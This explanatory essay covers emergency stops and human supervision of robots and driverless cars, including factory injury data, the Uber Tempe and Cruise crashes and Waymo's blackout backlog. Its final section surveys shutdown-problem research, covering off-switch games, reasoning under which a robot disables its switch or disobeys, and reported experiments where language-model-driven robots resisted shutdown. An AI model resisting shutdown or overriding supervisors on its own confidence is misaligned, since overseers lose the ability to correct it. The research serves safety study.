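| *Critical Hazard Factors* | Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported accidents | 369 | about 34 |

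Ohio's yearly count is higher than the national count of severe injuries because it includes cuts, bruises and sprains. The Korean figure can't show whether Korean factories are more dangerous, since the counts use different definitions of an accident.

Of the 77 severe accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused fractures to the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. A scanner set up to detect legs would miss a hand reaching past the edge of a guard, and finger amputations happen too quickly for anyone to press an emergency stop button.

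OSHA's severe injury reports cover 32 of 54 states and territories and record only amputations, lost eyes and hospital stays, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. They omit Michigan, which runs its own workplace safety programme and is tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

In the Ohio claims, about 21% of injuries came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and another 11% from falls, slips and trips. At least 19% involved a robot without power. A better stop button would have prevented few of these injuries, but better lifting aids or safer access might prevent some of them.

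The Ohio claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate rates, and the state system excludes most very large employers, which insure themselves. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

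They also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaborative robots, although arms designed to share a workspace with people were rare for much of this period. The category appears to include ordinary welding and material handling, so it is poor evidence of how dangerous modern collaborative arms are.

Deaths have continued since the period Layne studied. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" list five deaths between September 2022 and February 2024. A robot arm crushed one of the five, but another died of natural causes, so anyone counting robot deaths has to read the individual reports.

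### When somebody did reach the button

These counts cover people whom the safeguards failed to protect, so they include little about stops that worked. In one well-described success, a button press stopped a robot arm close to a dancer's thigh. Benford and colleagues add that the soft furniture the team had provided for safety may have made it harder for her to get away. The robot across the room kept moving, and the people working with it seemed unconcerned.

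Pressing the button helped because the person holding it was out of danger and already watching. A worker in Ohio who was working on an automated guided vehicle had neither advantage. He reached underneath the vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. A stop control is in the wrong place if a person can reach it only by putting a hand in front of a wheel.

### Why workers go round the safeguards

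At the die-casting plant, the interlocked gate was meant to keep people out while the robot ran. Stopping the robot for five minutes of cleaning would have meant about five fewer castings, and going through a gap in the rails avoided that loss.

In 2006 HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, estimated from a survey that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. The share for robots may be higher or lower, but even if it were a tenth as high, a factory with 100 protective devices would have about four that might not work when someone needed them.

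Motives include lost production and nuisance stops. Experience also seems to make people bolder. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the American operator and the four Japanese victims all had training and experience, and all had gone in to deal with a problem themselves. Two of the Japanese workers had climbed over a fence or a conveyor. The investigators also speculate that automation leaves some workers bored and looking for things to do, but they have little evidence.

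Higher fences help, but people sometimes climb them. In the 1980s, some European companies used fewer guards, hoping that workers would become more careful. The die-casting death is evidence against that approach, because the operator knew the rule and went in anyway. It would be better to make the safe route quick, with a gate beside the place that needs cleaning and a restart that takes seconds. Managers can also treat each bypass as a sign that the safeguard gets in the way of the work.

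### Humanoids in 2026

The best-known humanoid accidents so far have happened at public shows and in restaurants. Mint reports that one humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers told Mint they knew of no one killed or seriously injured by a humanoid, but they have a commercial interest in saying so, and few humanoids work close to people yet.

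At another demonstration in China, a humanoid robot kicked towards the engineer controlling it. He stepped aside, but seconds later it kicked again and knocked the remote control out of his hands. He picked up the remote, regained control and continued the show, according to Khaama Press, which relied on Fox News and videos from social media. Nobody reported an injury, and neither the developers nor the authorities have announced a cause.

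No person could have stopped the first kick in time, because a kick takes a fraction of a second. Only distance from the robot would have prevented it, and the child at the performance also needed to be farther away. Someone could in principle have prevented the second kick, since a few seconds are enough to press a button. But the engineer was busy avoiding the robot, and his only obvious means of stopping it was within range of its foot.

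A hold-to-run control would have triggered a stop as soon as it left his hands, ideally bringing the robot to a balanced stand. A second person standing well back with another stop control would also have helped. Organisers of public shows should require both measures because they cost little, even though the cause of the kicks is unknown.

### The stops that nobody counts

Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. That count would be the same however many deaths emergency stops had prevented, because the records leave out emergencies in which someone pressed the button in time. The records therefore can't show what share of emergencies an emergency stop ends safely.

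Accident rates are also scarce. Sanderson and colleagues cite one of the few, about one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. Neither that figure nor any of the factory counts includes the hours people spent within reach of a robot, whereas some driverless-car companies publish the miles their cars have driven along with their crashes.

Raw counts can mislead without data on how much time people spend near robots. In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a caged one, while the other 590 lacked enough information to tell. Uncaged robots might be more dangerous, or people might spend more time near them.

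The descriptions are also short. Those in the Ohio claims are one to three sentences long, which is seldom enough to show whether anyone saw the danger, tried to press a stop button or had bypassed a scanner. Sanders and colleagues want more structured and detailed reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number. A separate code for robots in injury databases would let researchers find cases without relying on keyword searches.

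Records of injuries also omit the harm that robots prevent by taking over heavy or dangerous work. Suresh and colleagues cite German research by Gihleb and colleagues (2022) that linked exposure to robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. These benefits are relevant to a company deciding whether to install a robot, but they don't show whether the robot's emergency stop works.

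Most of the evidence is about traditional factory arms. Mobile robots account for 6% of the Ohio claims, and the American counts provide almost no evidence about humanoids. A low number of injuries caused by humanoids in the next few years could simply mean that there are few humanoids, or that they still work behind barriers.

Companies could fill part of this gap with data that many robots can already record. A useful log would include the time of each emergency stop, the reason for it and how close the nearest person was, along with the hours the robot ran with people nearby. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues called for records of near misses. Workers would have to be able to report pressing the stop button needlessly without getting into trouble, or the log would miss many stops.

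## What have driverless cars shown about automatic stops and supervision?

Stopping late and stopping in the wrong place are both serious problems for a driverless car. At 70 kilometres per hour, it covers almost 20 metres every second, and wherever it stops, it may be in somebody's way. Investigators and regulators have published far more about driverless cars than about other robots, including second-by-second records of what the software did.

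### Tempe, 2018: detected for 5.6 seconds, never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

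| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
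| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | The driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not identify her steady movement across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

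Uber knew about jaywalkers, whereas the designers of the soldering robot had not thought of an empty cable holder. Uber trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company was relying on the driver to make up for a known gap in the software.

### Emergency braking that waited for the driver

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes very abruptly. It then held back braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

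Uber wanted to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, which was reasonable because other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. But it is difficult to justify not braking hard on the grounds that the car will hit someone anyway, since a slower impact does much less damage.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, about 18.4 metres would have remained, and the impact speed would have been:

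v = √(19.3² − 2 × 9 × 18.4) ≈ 6.4 metres per second

That is 23 kilometres per hour instead of 63. She might also have walked clear, because the slower car would have reached her later.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

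Volvo had a stake in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing nine months later, so those problems were not a good reason for going without the safeguard.

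### A distracted driver and a company that rarely checked

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. The driver would probably have had about a second more than that. The investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time available, but a car covers much less road in 2.1 seconds of braking than it does at full speed. A driver who was watching the road could probably have prevented the crash.

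The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and most checks followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this driver before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award.

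About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A second person could have noticed both the phone and the pedestrian.

The NTSB's findings support blaming Uber more than the agency's statement of probable cause does. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, so it should have expected some of them to lose concentration.

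Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, live monitoring of their attention and a top speed of 40 kilometres per hour. The software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation shows that Uber had fixed the known fault, but not how the software would handle other unexpected situations.

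### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision, and the car began to pull over while she was pinned beneath it. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

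The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash and found three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Because of these errors, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

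After a minor side collision, the minimal risk condition for a driverless car is to be parked at the side of the road. But if a person is under the car, the least dangerous thing it can do is stay still until rescuers arrive. The car carried out the standard manoeuvre for a side collision, although that was not the kind of accident that had happened.

A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the dragging once the car began to move. Even at walking speed, a car covers six metres in less than four seconds. In that time the supervisor would have needed to find the right camera image, understand it and send a command, so the decision to stay still has to be made before the car moves.

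Designers could set a much stricter condition for moving after a collision. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then stay stopped unless the chance that somebody is underneath or caught on it is below about one in 1,000. An estimate that low is hard to justify if the sensors disagree about where the impact happened. On a motorway, the danger from following traffic might make it safer to move, but on a city street the car should usually wait for a person to check.

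The accident also shows that a record of stops can mislead. Fortune, citing documents that Bloomberg News reviewed, reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. A database built from that account would list the event as a successful automatic stop.

Cruise published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The firm found no evidence that the company meant to deceive regulators. Cruise had played, or tried to play, regulators a video that showed its car dragging a pedestrian, but did not point it out.

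### San Francisco, 2025: hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited.

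According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such stops. In more than 96% of these, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

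Several accounts of the blackout confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area. That figure is the number of long stops, an average of about two per car, though some cars may have had none and others several.

The stops still did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all.

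Waiting at a dark traffic light for 30 seconds is a sensible precaution for one driverless car, but hundreds of cars waiting for several minutes can block a city. A legal commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raises the question of whether pausing in a traffic lane for remote help counts as a minimal risk condition. A short pause on a quiet street may qualify, but it no longer does once an ambulance is behind the car.

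### What a remote helper can do

In *remote assistance*, a person responds to the car's requests for information or suggests what to do, while the software controls the steering and brakes. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes the car over a radio link. Waymo says its staff provide only assistance. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as a partial exception, a US team that responds to crashes could move a stopped car.

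The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters most when the connection is slow or fails. Waymo puts the delay at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, according to TechYes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026). In 250 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about three and a half metres before a remote driver has begun to react. The delay hardly matters when a remote helper is responding to a request from a stationary car.

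Remote assistance is a safer design than remote driving for ordinary traffic. A car that gets no answer from a remote helper keeps waiting, while a remotely driven car that loses its link is moving without a driver and needs an automatic watchdog to stop it. But remote assistance cannot do the job Uber gave its test driver, because a helper who looks at a camera image only when the car requests help won't see a pedestrian the software has misclassified.

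Waymo (2026) said in a statement on remote assistance that it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so each hour of a helper's time covers roughly 340 miles of driving. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the helpers work in the Philippines and the other half in Arizona and Michigan.

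These figures show that the cars handle most of their driving without help, but not how often a car requests help or how long it waits for it. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies such questions in February 2026, and none disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

### How one blackout can overload the helpers

On an ordinary day, cars request help at different times for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours (an invented rate). On average, 25 helpers would be busy at any moment. The number would vary but seldom exceed 35, so a company with 70 helpers on duty would almost never have all of them busy at once.

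A blackout can make many cars need help at the same time. Suppose it affects 800 of the company's 3,000 cars, and each of them now needs a minute of help after every ten minutes of driving. They would keep about 73 helpers busy and the other 2,200 cars would need 18 more, so the company would need about 91 helpers but has only 70.

If 52 of the 70 helpers serve the cars in the blackout, the average wait there settles at a little over four minutes. If confusing scenes also make each request take two minutes instead of one, the average wait rises to about 19 minutes, which can leave a street blocked.

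The published figures do not fully explain Waymo's backlog. The company says its helpers' interactions typically last seconds. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had required 30 seconds of help, 70 helpers could have handled them all in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in a short burst, they took much longer than usual, or far fewer helpers were available. The filing doesn't give the number of requests, the time each took or the number of helpers on duty that evening.

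Failed phone networks may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular service, although Waymo's explanations mention only the number of requests. Waymo's own facilities also lost power, so it began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. A backup that depends on the same electricity as the traffic lights may fail in the same outage that makes it necessary.

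Reducing the number of requests helps more than hiring a few extra people. In the example, if the cars in the blackout could drive for 40 minutes between requests, 38 helpers would be enough for the whole fleet. Waymo has taken this approach and can now mark a region as having no power, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

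The drawback of this change is that nobody checks some of the decisions that a person used to confirm. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but it isn't clear how many of them a helper had approved. The change also prepares the fleet better for another blackout than for an earthquake or a flood, which could raise questions that nobody has anticipated.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the episode to Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management. This seems at least partly right, because nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. An alert or a fixed limit on waiting times could have shortened that delay.

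### The rules in 2026

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in December waited more than 50 minutes. But the limit applies only to the phone line, so a company could meet it and still take several minutes to answer requests from its own cars.

Waymo opposes a fixed response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing and response times will change as fleets grow and the cars improve. That argument is weaker against a limit on how long a car may block a lane, because a company could meet such a limit with better software, more helpers or quicker towing.

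The state already collects figures on stops of two minutes or more. Waymo treats the figures in its quarterly reports as confidential, but it released the December count voluntarily. Publishing the figures regularly would let cities see, before the next emergency, whether the problem is getting better.

Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who also studies driverless cars, want extra permit conditions for large fleets that would require companies to show they could handle a large-scale failure. A useful test would be to simulate a citywide blackout and measure how long the cars wait.

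U.S. Senator Edward Markey has called on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance, and he is preparing legislation. The companies currently decide for themselves how much network delay is acceptable. According to the commentary site Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators were stricter and long required about one remote operator for every three cars, but they have since relaxed the rule.

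### Safety monitors inside the car

Some newer services begin with an employee on board. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. The monitor could make the car stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. An Uber test driver, by contrast, had both, and steering, braking or accelerating immediately switched off the automatic driving.

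A stop control would be enough in some emergencies. In Tempe, full braking alone would have greatly reduced the impact, even in the last 1.2 seconds. But a monitor without pedals can't accelerate away from a lorry about to hit the car from the side, or steer a stopped car off a railway crossing.

An on-board monitor would be particularly useful after a collision like the one in San Francisco, because they could keep the car still, get out and look underneath. At a dark traffic light, they could also judge the situation without waiting for a connection, if the company allowed it. But a monitor can lose concentration. Uber later combined two people with live attention monitoring, which addresses this better than a single monitor but is too expensive for a commercial taxi service with thousands of cars.

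### What crash rates leave out

Developers argue that these incidents are exceptions in a good overall record. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo safety data compare the cars' crash rates with human benchmarks on surface streets. By December 2025, the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver.

If Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers is fair, it is a strong argument for the cars. A city that banned them because of one bad evening might have more people seriously injured. But Waymo chose the comparison, and the result depends on whether the human benchmark covers similar streets, times of day and weather.

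Even a fair comparison with human drivers measures the whole system, including the sensors, the driving software, the choice of routes, the automatic stops and the remote helpers. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and the driverless cars have 12. Without confirmations from the remote helpers, the cars might have had 13 crashes or 30. The reduction would be 88% in either case, so it can't show how much the helpers contributed.

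Crash rates also leave out some of the harm from automatic stops. They don't count an ambulance's 40-minute wait behind a stationary car. In San Francisco, the car made the woman's injuries worse by dragging her as it pulled over, but the crash would still have counted as one serious crash if the car had stayed still.

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash comes closer to isolating the effect of a stop, because it changed only the braking system and kept the car's speed and approach the same. Companies could run the same kind of simulation on recorded near misses. Waymo could study remote assistance by comparing collisions and the minutes its cars spent blocking traffic at similar intersections before and after it reduced the confirmation requests.

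## Could a robot's own software resist being switched off?

So far, stops have failed because people reacted too late, sensors missed something or designers made wrong assumptions. Software that plans ahead could add another cause, because being switched off can interfere with its task. Suppose the example arm's planning software scores each plan by how many parts the arm will hand over that day. An arm without power hands over none, so plans in which somebody presses the red button score badly. If the software can do anything to make a press less likely or less effective, it may select a plan that does so because that plan scores higher.

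Software can resist being switched off without fearing death or wishing to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that software which meets some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. For example, a robot arm that lost points for every dropped part might get its best score by being off.

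The argument applies only to robots whose software plans ahead, takes account of the stop and its consequences, and can influence the stop. A program that repeats a fixed path doesn't compare plans, so it can't favour one in which it stays on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that software may also give weight to what people want. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Well-designed software should likewise treat a request to stop as new information and change its plan. Thorstad mainly disputes that software resisting shutdown could cause an existential catastrophe, which requires much stronger assumptions than an injury in a factory does. But his objection raises the question of how much a request should change the plan, which matters in factories too.

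### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this question with a simple model. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has three choices:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene;
- switch itself off;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

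Suppose the example arm could save time by swinging parts across the workbench. This is worth +10 if it suits the worker and −20 if it puts the worker in danger. The software gives these a probability of 0.6 and 0.4. Its choices are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

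Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

Deferring to the person beats switching off only while the person's error rate, e, is below about 0.43. At 0.5, the person's decisions are no better than a coin toss, so a press of the off switch gives the robot no information about whether it should shut down, and deferring is worth −1.

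In a more detailed version of the game, people err mostly when little is at stake. This is probably too optimistic, because the person holding the button in the dance workshop hesitated even though a colleague could have been hurt.

### A confident robot gains less from deferring

Let p be the probability that the action is good. Acting is then worth 30p − 20, and deferring is worth 10p − e × (20 − 10p). As p rises, the two values move closer together:

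| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Gain over the next best choice | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

In the shape-sorting experiment, people needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's successes. Software that was 99% confident and had an accurate model of such supervisors would act without waiting for them.

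A press also has less effect when the software is more confident. If the person errs 10% of the time, a press lowers a 60% estimate to about 14%, and carrying on would be worth about −16. But a press lowers a 99% estimate only to about 92%, so the software would calculate that the press was probably a mistake and that carrying on was still worth 7.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

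gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how strongly the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from deferring when it is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. It gains less when it strongly expects a good or bad result and the person often overrules it.

Acting without waiting for the supervisor can be a mistake when the software is overconfident. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that its action is right when the true chance is 60%, and its supervisor errs 5% of the time. Acting loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would gain 5.3. The robots that most need correcting may therefore be the ones whose software assigns the least value to correction.

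*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people are fallible, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch. But designers can't solve this by making the software as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything and get little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which the robot must be uncertain enough to accept correction without being too uncertain to be useful.

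### What if the robot's model of people is wrong?

Uncertainty helps only if the software is uncertain about the right things. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a single sign error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person prefers.

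In 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the software scores the risky action at +2 or +54. Both scores are higher than the safe action's, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the person loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the most the robot can earn in the game.

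Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty formula also determines whether the software obeys it. If the command instead overrides the formula, the person can score 0.9 on average. This benefit disappears if the software can act so that the command never reaches it. Carey also considers giving the software the same score for shutting down as for carrying on, but this fails if avoiding the command brings even a trivial reward.

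Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

One reply is to give the software separate safety goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out a few, including telling the truth, avoiding irreversible harm and keeping the off switch working, and proves that together they guarantee deference in a version of the game. The proof applies only to software that has these goals, and it doesn't show that training has instilled them. A wrong sign in the goal about the off switch would also bring back Carey's problem.

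### What if the person is unreliable or knows less?

Sometimes a robot should disobey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car in *Should Robots be Obedient?* The car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They prove that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want from their orders can do better than one that obeys every order.

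This again depends on an accurate model. If the model leaves out something people care about, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose the arm's software has no information about heat, and a worker keeps stopping the arm because the parts are too hot to hold. The software can't explain these stops, so it may treat them as errors and give the worker's next order less weight. Including irrelevant factors in the model makes a robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend using more complex models and erring on the side of obedience.

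The case for obedience is especially strong for a factory arm's stop button, because a needless stop usually delays work by only a few minutes, while ignoring the button could result in someone losing a hand. A child's stop command in a car on a motorway is different, because stopping there is dangerous. Even then, it is safer for designers to decide in advance who can stop the car and how than to let the software judge each command.

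A robot may also have information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can make it best for the robot not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

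| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The older code does little damage on the wrong computer, so asking before running it isn't worthwhile.

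Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can sometimes make the robot defer less. Deferring is always among the robot's best choices if the person has all the information the robot has, but a supervisor with one camera view has much less.

The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about people's preferences only from whether someone presses the off switch. If it has other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore points out that the robot's deference depends on its other sources of information.

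### How interruptions can bias learning

Stops can also change what a robot learns if it keeps learning on the job. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and somebody then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers still consider the boxes outside more important.

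Orseau and Armstrong call a robot *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't bias its behaviour in the long run, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. Whether this prevents the bias depends on the robot's learning rule.

Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action and update the estimate after every step:

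- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is close to 1 and only the next reward counts. Q-learning assigns a trip outside a value of about 1, because carrying a box is still the best action there, even when somebody forces a shutdown. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its average and assigns the trip a value of about 0.5, so a robot using Sarsa stays indoors.

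Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one somebody forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that one such method, policy gradient, is not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix methods of this kind.

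The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot keeps trying every action, so a press of the stop button can't always work while the robot is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot would ignore about 14% of presses after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop.

It would be better to let every press of the stop button work, even though the robot learns less about situations in which people keep stopping it. Designers can also finish the training and then freeze the software, because interruptions can't bias a robot that no longer learns.

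### Resistance in experiments

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* found that a robot run by a language model sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

Software may resist shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish its task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced resistance by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to this cause by examining the model's reasoning in a test without a robot. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. This fits Russell's coffee argument, in which staying on matters only because the task requires it.

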